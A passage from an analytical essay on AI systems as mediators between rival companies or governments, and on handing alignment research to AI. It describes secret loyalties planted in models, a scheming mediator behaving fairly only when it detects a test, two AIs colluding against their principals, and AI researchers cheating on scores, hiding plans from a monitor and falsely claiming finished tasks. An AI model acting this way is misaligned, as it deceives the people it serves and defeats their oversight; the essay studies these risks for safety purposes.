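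The protection is weaker if the mediator can change what the parties want or believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts changed people's minds in text conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the British policy questions for debate and had about eight paid hours to research them. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised about three times as much in extra charitable donations as professional fundraisers did.

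The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

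When people answered the same questions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is a concern for agreements that have to last.

The study is a poor guide to how diplomats would behave. Its participants were paid volunteers with little at stake and no advisers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them, which a mediator would not have. But a mediator does have to explain why a deal is attractive, and a biased mediator could do that without saying anything false, by emphasizing the facts that favor its proposal. So a party's consent is good evidence that it expected to gain when it signed, but much weaker evidence that it had judged the deal for itself.

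The experiment with slower AI suggests an easy precaution. The parties could limit a mediator to a few short messages a day. The limit would apply only to what it writes to people, so it could still search through any number of possible deals. It might still be as persuasive as a very good debater, so the limit would reduce the problem without removing it.

### Ways to test a mediator

Testers can invent a dispute, assign each side a limit and compare the mediator's proposals with the division that the agreed standard requires. They know the true limits and can run as many disputes as they want, which solves the two worst problems in auditing real deals. In the 100-unit example, about 1,800 runs would be enough to detect a tilt of one unit. The disputes can also be fairly realistic. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes AgentMediation, a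 system in which AI agents act out mediations that draw on real disputes and researchers vary the factors they want to study.

A model may recognize that a simulated dispute is a test. Real negotiators contradict themselves, refer to last week's news and attach long technical annexes, while invented ones tend to have tidy positions. A scheming mediator could be fair whenever a dispute looked artificial. Running more simulations wouldn't help, since it would behave well in all of them. Testers can make the simulations harder to spot, for instance by reusing documents from old negotiations, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Simulations are much better at finding ordinary bias, which a model isn't trying to hide.

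Testers can also run the same dispute twice with the parties' names exchanged. Suppose an unbiased mediator would divide 100 units by giving 55 to side A and 45 to side B, but this mediator gives 5 extra units to a company it favors. Side A then gets 60 when the favored company is on that side and 50 when it is on side B, even though only the names have changed. Testers can see this difference without knowing what a fair division would be. Because each dispute is compared with itself, a few pairs can reveal a bias that would otherwise take dozens of deals to find.

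But swapping names only catches favoritism toward a name. A mediator that favors whichever side writes better, or whichever wants the shorter pause, will still pass. It is also hard to hide who the parties are in a real dispute. A model could probably recognize the United States and China from their chip supplies and alliances, whatever the testers called them, and if the testers swapped those circumstances too, the text would obviously be a test. The method works best with invented companies, but a secret loyalty to a real company might never affect the mediator's proposals in those cases.

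The parties could seal an encrypted record of everything the mediator received and wrote, and agree to open it after a set period, such as five years. If they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record when they sign, nobody can alter it later without the others noticing. Investigators could then see how the mediator behaved in a real negotiation, which it couldn't dismiss as a test. They could also check any reported lack of overlap against what the parties had told the mediator.

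The verdict would come too late for the party that lost out, and it would cover few cases. The records would also contain the limits the parties stated, including any lies. A government may not want its rival to read those even after five years, since its next negotiation may be about the same issue. If it expects the records to come out, it may be less candid with the mediator. The parties could show the records only to an auditor they both accept, but then they would have to trust the auditor as well.

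Besides running an older model alongside a newer one, the parties could compare mediators from different developers. If they have three mediators and a single number to settle, they could agree in advance to take the middle proposal, so that one bad mediator can't push the result outside the range of the two honest proposals. For example, if the mediators propose 53, 56 and 60 for A, the parties use 56. If someone has corrupted the third mediator and it proposes 75 instead, the result is still 56.

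This protects the parties without requiring them to work out which mediator is at fault. It fails if two of the three mediators share a bias, which is quite possible when developers train their models on much the same text. A package with many terms also has no obvious middle. Each extra mediator adds another way for a party's limit to leak, so governments might well prefer one mediator they have studied closely to three they have not.

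**Each side's own advisers**, including lawyers, technical experts and AI systems, can look for vague wording, missing safeguards and terms worse than having no deal. They can also pass the mediator's terms on to the people who decide, leaving out its attempts to persuade. This is the most practical check of the five, because negotiators already work this way and neither side has to trust anyone new.

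Advisers know only their own side's limit, so they can't calculate the fair division, but they can work out what a proposal implies about the other side's limit. In the 100-unit example, B's advisers would see that a share of 40 makes sense only if A's limit is about 40. If their research suggests that A would accept 30, they have a reason to push back. This check depends on how much they know about the rival, so it would protect a government with a good intelligence service far more than one without.

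## Why rivals must each be convinced

An AI adviser that works for one side needs only that side's trust. On November 27, 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, told a Moscow conference that AI helps people prepare for negotiations. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reported that he described giving a model a draft diplomatic agreement and asking how the draft could better reflect Russia's stance. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reported that he also wanted people to check the results every time. He didn't say whether he had used such a tool himself.

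Bias is useful in a tool like this. Russian officials can run a Russian model on Russian computers, compare its suggestions with their own instructions and stop using it if they are dissatisfied. Ukraine and the United States, which resumed three-way talks with Russia that month, don't need to approve it or even know about it.

If the same governments wanted to share one AI mediator, a Russian model would have to be acceptable to Washington and Kyiv, and an American model would have to be acceptable to Moscow. Each government would be disclosing the worst terms it could accept, so each would want to know who had trained the AI and who could read its records.

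The same evidence can satisfy the developer and leave the rival unconvinced. Say that an American company builds a mediator for talks with a Chinese competitor. The American company knows its own staff and training data, so it puts the chance that the model secretly favors the American side at 1 percent. The Chinese company puts it at 20 percent. An auditor whom both accept then examines the model with a method that catches 58 percent of hidden loyalties and never raises a false alarm. The auditor finds nothing. If q is the chance a company believed in before the audit and d is the share of loyalties the audit catches, the chance it should believe in afterwards is

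q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

That comes to 0.4 percent for the American company and 9.5 percent for the Chinese one. If the Chinese company will accept a risk of at most 1 percent, it needs four clean audits of this quality. The audits would also have to be independent, but in practice, if one audit misses a loyalty, the next will often miss it for the same reason. The company also has to believe that the auditor examined the model that will run in the talks.

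### A mediator that only wants a deal has reason to lie

Even if both sides are sure that a mediator has no favorite, they may have good reason not to believe what it tells them. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) modeled a mediator that knows something about one state's willingness to fight and can pass it on to the other. With his illustrative values, two states might be disputing 100 units of territory, of which the first holds 60. The first state expects a war to leave it with 40 units, minus costs worth 30, so it would rather keep the 60 it has. The second expects 60 units from a war, minus costs between 0 and 40 that only it knows. If its costs are below 20, it will fight unless it gets more than its present 40 units. The mediator has a source that is right six times out of ten about whether the costs are below 20.

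If the first state believes the mediator, its best offer is 50 units when the mediator says that the rival probably won't fight, and about 58 when the mediator says that it probably will. If the source indicates that the rival won't fight, an honest report leads to an offer of 50 and a 20 percent chance of war, while a false warning leads to an offer of about 58 and a 3 percent chance. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore give the false warning. It would give the same warning if the source indicated that the rival will fight, so the warning contains no information and the first state should ignore it.

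A mediator that partly shares the first state's interests is more believable, because an unnecessary concession harms the mediator too. In this example, if war harms the mediator as much as it harms the first state, the mediator has to care about the terms at least 78 percent as much as that state does to be believed.

Kydd gives two historical cases. In 1982, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, Russia told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish the theory, and Kydd notes that another scholar doubts that Russia was still aligned with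 Milosevic or that the invasion threat mattered much.

A mediator of an AI pause would often have a different job, vouching for each company to the other. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, found that a mediator needs different motives for this job. In his second model, two players would like to cooperate, but each fears that the other will cheat. For example, with made-up numbers, a company might get 1 point if both companies pause, 0 if neither does, half a point if it cheats while the other pauses, and −2 if it pauses while the other cheats. Pausing is then its better choice only if it thinks the other is at least 80 percent likely to pause.

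Suppose the first company is reliable, but the mediator thinks the second is only 60 percent likely to keep its word. A mediator that cares only about getting a pause will still vouch for the second company, because vouching gives a 60 percent chance of a pause and a warning gives none. If the mediator instead values a pause at 1 and counts one company cheating the other as a loss of 2, vouching is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so it gives the warning. It would vouch if it were 90 percent sure of the second company, because vouching would then be worth 0.7.

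Kydd calls this second kind of mediator "exploitation averse" and shows that no other kind can be honest with both sides in a single round of talks. A mediator that wants a moderate outcome tends to be exploitation averse, unless it fears conflict so much that it will say anything to prevent it. A mediator biased toward one company can still be honest with that company about its rival, but not with the rival, because it wouldn't mind seeing the rival cheated. The two models are therefore compatible. A side's own adviser is well placed to tell it that a concession is necessary, while a mediator that vouches for both sides needs to dislike seeing either cheated.

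A mediator's concern for its reputation can partly replace the right motives. In Kydd's repeated game, nobody rehires a mediator that vouched for a cheat, so the prospect of future work keeps even a slightly biased mediator honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democratic states lose more by deceiving because their media are more likely to uncover it. Reputation would work less well for AI. A model has no career to protect, and its developer may retire it before anyone discovers a lie. The developer does have a reputation, but if it is also a party to the talks, it could gain more from dishonestly mediating one pause agreement than it would lose in mediation business.

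If developers reward an AI mediator for every agreement the parties sign, they will train it to favor agreement, and that preference is what makes a mediator unbelievable in both of Kydd's models. Training it to be honest is better, because a mediator that won't say what it doesn't believe, even when a lie would save the talks, doesn't need carefully balanced preferences about the outcome.

Human mediators can promise the same thing, but nobody can test a diplomat by repeating the same talks hundreds of times. Testers could do this with an AI, reversing the intelligence report in half of the runs to see whether its warnings change. Kydd sets aside economists' models in which the mediator mechanically follows a rule, because a real mediator who wants peace would break the rule rather than let a war start. An AI could come closer than any person to following a rule mechanically, but this would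 be an advantage only if both rivals could confirm that the AI follows the rule.

### Loyalty to the developer's side

The rival's most obvious fear is that the mediator secretly works for the company or country that built it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone has deliberately given a model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without users or auditors knowing. A mediator could also favor its developer without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

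The rivals could learn almost nothing from a few real deals about whether the proposals were tilted, so they would have to look for the loyalty in the model before the talks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well audits find hidden behaviors. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, and all had been trained not to confess. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it had the most useful extra tool.

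Those averages include behaviors that are easy to notice, such as constant flattery, so the rate for political loyalties could be quite different. Another of the 14 behaviors, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, is close to what a rival company would fear. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, but with one of the tools it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Its success rate averaged only 22 percent across all the tools on the models that were best at concealment.

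The results of a real audit would also be harder to act on than these. Sheshadri and colleagues could say which of the ten guesses was right because they knew what they had planted. A government whose auditors reported ten suspicions about a real mediator would not know whether one of them was a real loyalty or all ten were false alarms.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found a model's hidden objective. However, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) reported that audits from outside the model seldom found a planted loyalty to a politician, even when the auditors knew which politician. Checks of the training data did better.

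If that holds more widely, the best evidence of a loyalty is in the training data, which developers treat as a trade secret. A rival may never see the data that the developer can check every day, and may have to rely on the weaker kind of audit.

Auditors may get better tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviors without the auditor having to know what triggers them, though nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods. It requires the model's weights or the developer's cooperation, so a rival would again need more access than an ordinary customer has.

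Mediation makes secret loyalties easier to find in one way. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that when a model is loyal to a specific actor, defenders can start by testing how it treats that actor. The list of possible beneficiaries is very long for a general-purpose assistant, but for a mediator the first to check are the developer, its government and the parties themselves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also advises governments not to get their testing tools from the supplier of the system being tested. Two rivals would probably each insist on using their own tools.

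### Leaking what the parties confide

A mediator that favors no one can still harm a party by revealing its secrets. The right to refuse a bad proposal gives little protection against this, because the rival can use what it has learned in every later negotiation. Secrets might also leak outside the model, if the company that runs the servers reads the records or a foreign intelligence service breaks in and copies them.

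The mediator can also reveal too much in what it writes. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave four groups of three students a chatbot that monitored their discussion for signs of disagreement. When it detected disagreement, it questioned each student privately and then posted an anonymous summary for the group. Cheng and colleagues warn that such summaries may misrepresent or overexpose what people said in private, and recommend letting people revise or withhold their part before anyone else reads it.

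Anonymity partly hides who said what in a group of three, but not at all in talks between two companies. If the mediator writes that "one participant could accept four months", both companies know which of them that is.

Even a mediator that only answers yes or no reveals some information. Suppose the challenger has told the mediator the shortest pause it would accept, and the leader knows only that this is between zero and eight months. The leader claims that the longest pause it would accept is four months and asks whether a deal exists. If the answer is yes, it claims two months and asks again. Each answer halves the range, so three questions locate the challenger's limit to within a month. The parties could prevent this by allowing each side one answer per negotiation, but then an honest company that made a mistake in its first submission couldn't correct it.

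### An AI that is fair to both and serves neither

The hardest failure for rivals to notice is a mediator that treats them equally while pursuing its own aims. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives an example. In the ending where the arms race continues, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty for their governments and together design a new AI to enforce it. Each government believes the new AI will serve both countries, but it serves aims that the two older AIs agreed on between themselves, and it eventually kills almost everyone.

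The scenario exposes a gap in the usual checks, though it is fiction and so isn't evidence that this will happen. Rivals who suspect each other are partly protected against favoritism, because the losing side has a strong reason to look for it. In the scenario, both sides compare their treatment, find no difference and have less reason to keep looking. Swapping the parties' names in a test also reveals nothing, because the mediator treats both names the same.

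A milder version could occur in talks about a pause. The mediator might propose that both companies let copies of the mediator monitor their data centers, with authority to shut down machines. The burden is equal, and each company may be pleased that the other has accepted it, though neither has asked whether the pause needs that clause.

Reviewers could look for such terms by asking, for every clause that gives an AI system more access or authority, whether a weaker clause would do the same job, and preferring the weaker one if it would. The parties can also bar the AI that drafts the agreement from any part in enforcing it. In *AI 2027* the disaster depends on both governments handing real power to the treaty AI. An AI that only writes proposals could do comparable harm only if people accepted a long series of bad clauses.

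### Sealed hardware, joint training and open weights

Several proposals aim to give both rivals evidence about the same mediator. The most developed one runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. Even the computer's owner can't see what happens inside, and the chip can produce evidence, called attestation, of which program it is running. The two companies would first agree on the model and its instructions. Each would then encrypt its limits so that only the sealed program could read them. The program would return either a proposed deal or a report that no deal is possible, then delete everything else.

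Attestation lets both sides know that the model they tested is the one receiving their secrets in the talks. Without it, a developer could let its rival audit an honest model and then use a different one. Attestation also keeps the operator of the servers from reading the records.

Neither side can tell from attestation how the model will behave. If the audits missed a hidden loyalty, the sealed chip will run the disloyal model as securely as an honest one. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker. American companies design several of the best-known chips of this kind, so a Chinese negotiator would have to believe that neither the maker nor the American government had kept a backdoor.

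For simple questions, the rivals can avoid trusting any single machine. In secure multi-party computation, their computers exchange encrypted messages to work out an answer jointly, without either side learning the other's input. Colleagues could find out who earns the most without revealing their salaries, and two companies could find out whether any length of pause suits both. But the method needs an exact formula, and nobody can write one for whether an exemption for safety research is compatible with another company's idea of a pause.

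In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues suggested replacing the formula with a capable model. The model would read each party's secrets under strict limits on what goes in and comes out, and it would keep no memory afterwards. This would extend private computation to questions that people can only express in ordinary language, but it would also weaken the guarantee. Both rivals can check the mathematics behind a cryptographic method, but they can't check in the same way that a model won't reveal a secret when a clever negotiator tries to extract it.

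Much of the protection therefore comes from limiting the model's output. A model that may answer only yes or no can leak very little in a single negotiation, however disloyal it is. A model that writes a page of terms can leak far more, but the parties need a page of terms when they are trading length against inspections. They could have the model suggest possible packages using only public information, then use a cryptographic method to test in secret which of them both sides accept. They would lose the trades that a mediator could find only by knowing what each side cares about.

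**Joint training** would let both sides watch the mediator being made and inspect all of its training data. This could be valuable, because data checks did much better than questioning in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. But a company that shows a rival how it trains its best models gives away part of the lead it wanted to protect. The companies could give away less by using an older, published method, since mediation doesn't seem to need the strongest models. Even then, either side might subtly sabotage the training, and the side with the better researchers would be more likely to succeed.

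If each company uses its own model, neither has to trust the other's. The models could negotiate on the companies' behalf, but then no single system would see both companies' limits, and the original problem of hidden terms would return. Alternatively, both models could see everything inside sealed hardware and release only a proposal that both endorse. A loyal model from either side would reject a deal that unfairly favored the other, but the two might also reject nearly every deal. And if both models were misaligned, they could agree on something that suited themselves but neither company, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*.

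With open code and weights, both rivals could test the mediator as much as they liked on their own computers. Neither rival would have to rely on the developer's test results or reveal what it was testing for. The developer would lose much of its advantage in access, but it would still know more about the training data unless it published that too. Having the weights also helps less than one might expect. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, tools that examine a model's internal workings found fewer hidden behaviors than the best tools that use only its responses to prompts.

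Open weights would also let each party run thousands of practice negotiations to learn which claims and phrases win it better terms, and then use them in the real talks. A large government could afford more practice runs than a small one. The parties could limit the advantage of rehearsing by choosing one of several approved models at random on the morning of the talks, although each side would then have to audit several models.

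### Neutrality in the eyes of the parties

People may accept an AI as neutral in one role and reject it in another, regardless of what audits find. In Cheng and colleagues' study, students played the technical, business and design members of a project team and were given conflicting priorities. They had 15 minutes to divide ten points of resources among three tasks. Afterwards they compared the chatbot to a secretary, a listener or a moderator. They saw it as neutral because it organized their views without having a side of its own.

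In a workshop after the task, the students liked the idea of such an AI also giving strategic advice or challenging the team's assumptions, but they began to doubt its neutrality and its right to influence the decision. One pointed out that it can't take responsibility for what it says. Another expected that people in a deadlock would dismiss the AI's judgment by saying it didn't understand the situation. The students worried less about it translating between specialties, because that is closer to organizing what people have already said.

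This evidence is thin because there were only 12 students, the conflict was scripted, and the students had only imagined AI in the roles that worried them. But if the pattern holds for governments, they will accept an AI facilitator more readily than an AI deal-finder or arbitrator. A party that dislikes a proposal or a ruling could question the AI's right to judge, even if it accepted the AI's neutrality when the talks began.

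Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025) draws on roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies. It treats mediation mainly as a way of building relationships between people, and warns that a focus on the technology could derail that work. It also says that parties to armed conflict rarely decide by simply weighing costs and benefits. If so, a government might refuse an AI mediator that its own experts had approved, because its leaders or its public would not accept an agreement from a machine.

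Dialogue Action therefore treats AI as support for human mediators. A mediator both sides trust could use the AI's analysis privately and then make proposals under their own name. This would answer the student's complaint about responsibility. But it wouldn't reveal a hidden bias in the analysis, and it might make one harder to find if the parties trusted the mediator and stopped examining the AI.

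### When an imperfect mediator is good enough

Leaders might not need anything close to proof before they accept a deal negotiated by AI. Rivals nearly always have some agreement they would both prefer to war, because war destroys things they could otherwise divide. They fail to reach it when they hide information or can't make credible promises. By the time AI makes these disputes most dangerous, leaders may already depend on AI systems to run much of their armed forces and economies. The systems they already trust would then negotiate for them and explain why a deal is worth accepting. The deal would only have to be better than the alternative, which might be a preventive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

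How much a government needs to trust the mediator depends on how well it would do without a deal. Suppose an honest deal is worth 60 to the government, no deal is worth 40, and a deal in which the mediator betrays it is worth 0. The government should accept if it puts the chance of betrayal below one in three. If no deal is worth only 10, it should accept as long as that chance is below five in six.

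Kydd's first model also gives the argument some support. When an adviser that shares a leader's interests recommends a concession, the leader has good reason to believe it. Each side could therefore learn about the shared mediator from its own AI, without having to take the other side's word.

But the arithmetic is also alarming, because a desperate government can reasonably accept a mediator it has barely checked, and its desperation doesn't make the mediator any safer. If the mediator's betrayal would also harm people outside the talks, as it does in *AI 2027*, the government's calculation leaves out most of the harm. The argument also assumes that each leader's own AI is trustworthy, since a second opinion from an untrustworthy AI adds nothing.

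Even people who find the hopeful argument plausible see problems with it. Every method of verification itself needs verifying. AI systems might also be loyal to the leaders personally and help them reach a settlement at everyone else's expense. AI enforcement could then make that settlement permanent. The usual answer to the verification problem is that rivals can accept some uncertainty, and that very capable AIs could find better ways to inspect each other than people have. That may be right, but it relies on abilities nobody has demonstrated.

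Critics doubt that higher stakes will push rivals toward agreement. If each side believes the winner will take everything, the fear of losing may lead one to attack before talks succeed. Rapid progress also makes promises harder to keep, because a pause may suit both companies in January, but by June one of them may have a strong reason to break it. Higher stakes can favor agreement only if AI improves bargaining faster than it improves one side's chance of winning outright. Building a mediator and then convincing both sides that it is safe to use could take longer than the race itself.

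## Alignment research compared with mediation

An AI company can start using its own AI for alignment research immediately, without a rival's agreement. The risk depends on how much of the work people still check. AI systems might do alignment research as well as the best human experts, perhaps still under human supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a handoff, after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

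How alignment research compares with mediation depends heavily on how much of the research AI does. An AI research assistant might propose a training method that reduces how much a model flatters its users, and a person would rerun the experiment before anyone relied on the method. If people handed the research over to AI systems, those systems would choose the problems, run the experiments, decide whether the next model was safe and then help to build it.

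### How people can check research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up or down. For example, researchers can test whether a new training method reduces flattery by counting how often the model gives in to a user's false claim before and after the training.

Much other alignment research is ordinary empirical science. For example, researchers might find a pattern inside a model that seems to appear when it lies. They would have to argue about what the pattern means, but they could test each interpretation with further experiments, which tend to rule out the wrong ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this work because people have a good record of judging research in physics and biology.

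Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. An example is an argument that a method that works on today's models will still work on models much more intelligent than people. No experiment can settle that in advance. His examples from outside AI are philosophy, futurism and "certain kinds of political debate", where disagreements can last for generations.

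Mediation is mostly like conceptual research. To judge whether a pause agreement is fair or will last, two companies have to weigh arguments that reasonable people rank differently. Their officials' approval of the draft doesn't settle either question, and the companies can't see how a different agreement would have turned out.

Mediation is in one respect harder to judge than a conceptual argument, because the fairness of a deal depends on limits that the parties keep secret, while researchers who disagree about an argument can all read the whole of it. But a company usually knows its own interests better than anyone knows how a superhuman AI would behave, so it can at least turn down a deal that is clearly worse than no deal.

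### What AI researchers can do so far

AI systems already do well at alignment research when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

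Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

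A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 would therefore score one half. The program combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero overall. This mattered because when the AI researchers worked on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

With several tests, the gains did carry over. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

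Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labor in which people choose the tests, AI systems search for promising methods and people refine them.

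A monitor caught the AIs doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also ran a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. But people had chosen the ten faults and the audit, so the trial provides no evidence about faults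 that nobody listed.

AI systems have done much worse without a numerical score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. Agents running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

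The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they lacked judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the research.

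Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, although newer models may do better.

The AI reviewers' performance is hard to interpret. The agents' own reviewer was right never to accept a draft, but both papers were poor, so it might reject everything. That would be a serious problem in a handoff, where AI systems would have to recognize good research as well as bad.

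These results suggest that a research assistant is already useful for work with clear tests, while a handoff would need much better judgment than these agents showed. Mediation seems to need less technical ability than either, since older models have found good trades in small disputes. It requires modeling people well, but Carlsmith notes that alignment research can also involve human psychology and game theory.

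### How a mistake reaches the next AI

Suppose an AI doing alignment research designs a test for deception that misses one form of it. A company relies on the test to approve its next model, which deceives people in that way. The new model then helps design the tests for its successor, and it could leave the gap open and may have a reason to.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain like this could go wrong even if no AI were scheming. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Current models already make misleading claims when a task is too hard. The paper cites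 an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task 29 percent of the time.

Even accurate studies can lead to a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which would miss a scheming model 30 percent of the time and would never flag an honest one. None of the ten detects scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls below one in 600,000.

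Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case every study would miss the scheming. The remaining chance is then about

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent.

The company would have the same ten studies in either case, but the risk would be more than 10,000 times higher in the second. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people have time to compare.

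In most sciences, later research corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only after they have released a dangerous AI.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of AI inherits the misalignment of the one that built it and is also more capable. According to the paper, people already review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it. A flaw that the reviewing agents share could therefore keep evidence of misalignment from reaching people.

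Mistakes in mediation usually spread less than mistakes in alignment research. If each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw over ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Ten mediated deals with the same failure rate have the same chance of including a bad one. But a flaw in the third AI can pass to all seven that follow, while a bad third deal may leave the other deals unharmed. Deals about AI development are an exception, because a pause agreement with a badly chosen exemption could affect every later model.

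Each generation of AI might have fewer flaws than the last, rather than more. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference" in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). An AI in this basin is aligned and wise enough to make its successors more aligned and wiser, so the first one doesn't have to be perfect. If each generation removed a third of the flaws it inherited, fewer than 2 percent would be left after ten generations, whereas if each added a tenth, there would be about 2.6 times as many as at the start. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach.

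### Repeated experiments and one company's trust

Researchers at another company can repeat an alignment experiment, perhaps with another developer's AI systems. This would expose lucky results, invented data and many mistakes specific to one model. It is much less likely to expose a shared assumption, such as the belief that a model that is honest in tests will be honest in use. Being able to repeat experiments is still an advantage over mediation, because two rivals who negotiated the same pause again with a different mediator would know the first result and bargain differently.

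Being able to check the results also makes sabotage less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks a company could, as a temporary measure, get useful research even from a scheming AI if people had very reliable ways to check the work and to stop the AI from doing harm by other means. He finds the idea frightening and would first look for another plan. He thinks it could work better for experiments than for conceptual research. The approach would hardly work for mediation, because a scheming mediator would have to learn the parties' secrets before it could help them.

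Carlsmith hopes that the checkable research, if it goes well, can make the rest easier to check. AI systems could run many experiments on ways to detect scheming, read a model's internal workings and help people judge difficult arguments. A company could then gradually trust AI with more conceptual work.

An AI company can start using its model for alignment research once the company itself trusts the model enough. It has the model's weights and training data, can watch the model work for months, and can start with experiments that would waste only an afternoon if they failed. In mediation, two rivals would both need to trust the AI before either told it anything valuable.

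That makes alignment research easier to start, but it also removes a safeguard. A rival that refuses a mediator may prevent a good agreement, but it may also prevent a disaster. Nobody outside a company has equivalent power over its internal research unless a government or outside auditor steps in, so if the company adopts a flawed method, people who had no say may suffer the consequences.

### What a handoff would require

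In Redwood Research's version of a handoff, AI systems would do nearly all the work of developing their successors, manage outside dangers and make strategic decisions. Redwood Research proposes that before people allow this, the AI systems should meet roughly these conditions:

- They are not scheming or secretly trying to gain power.
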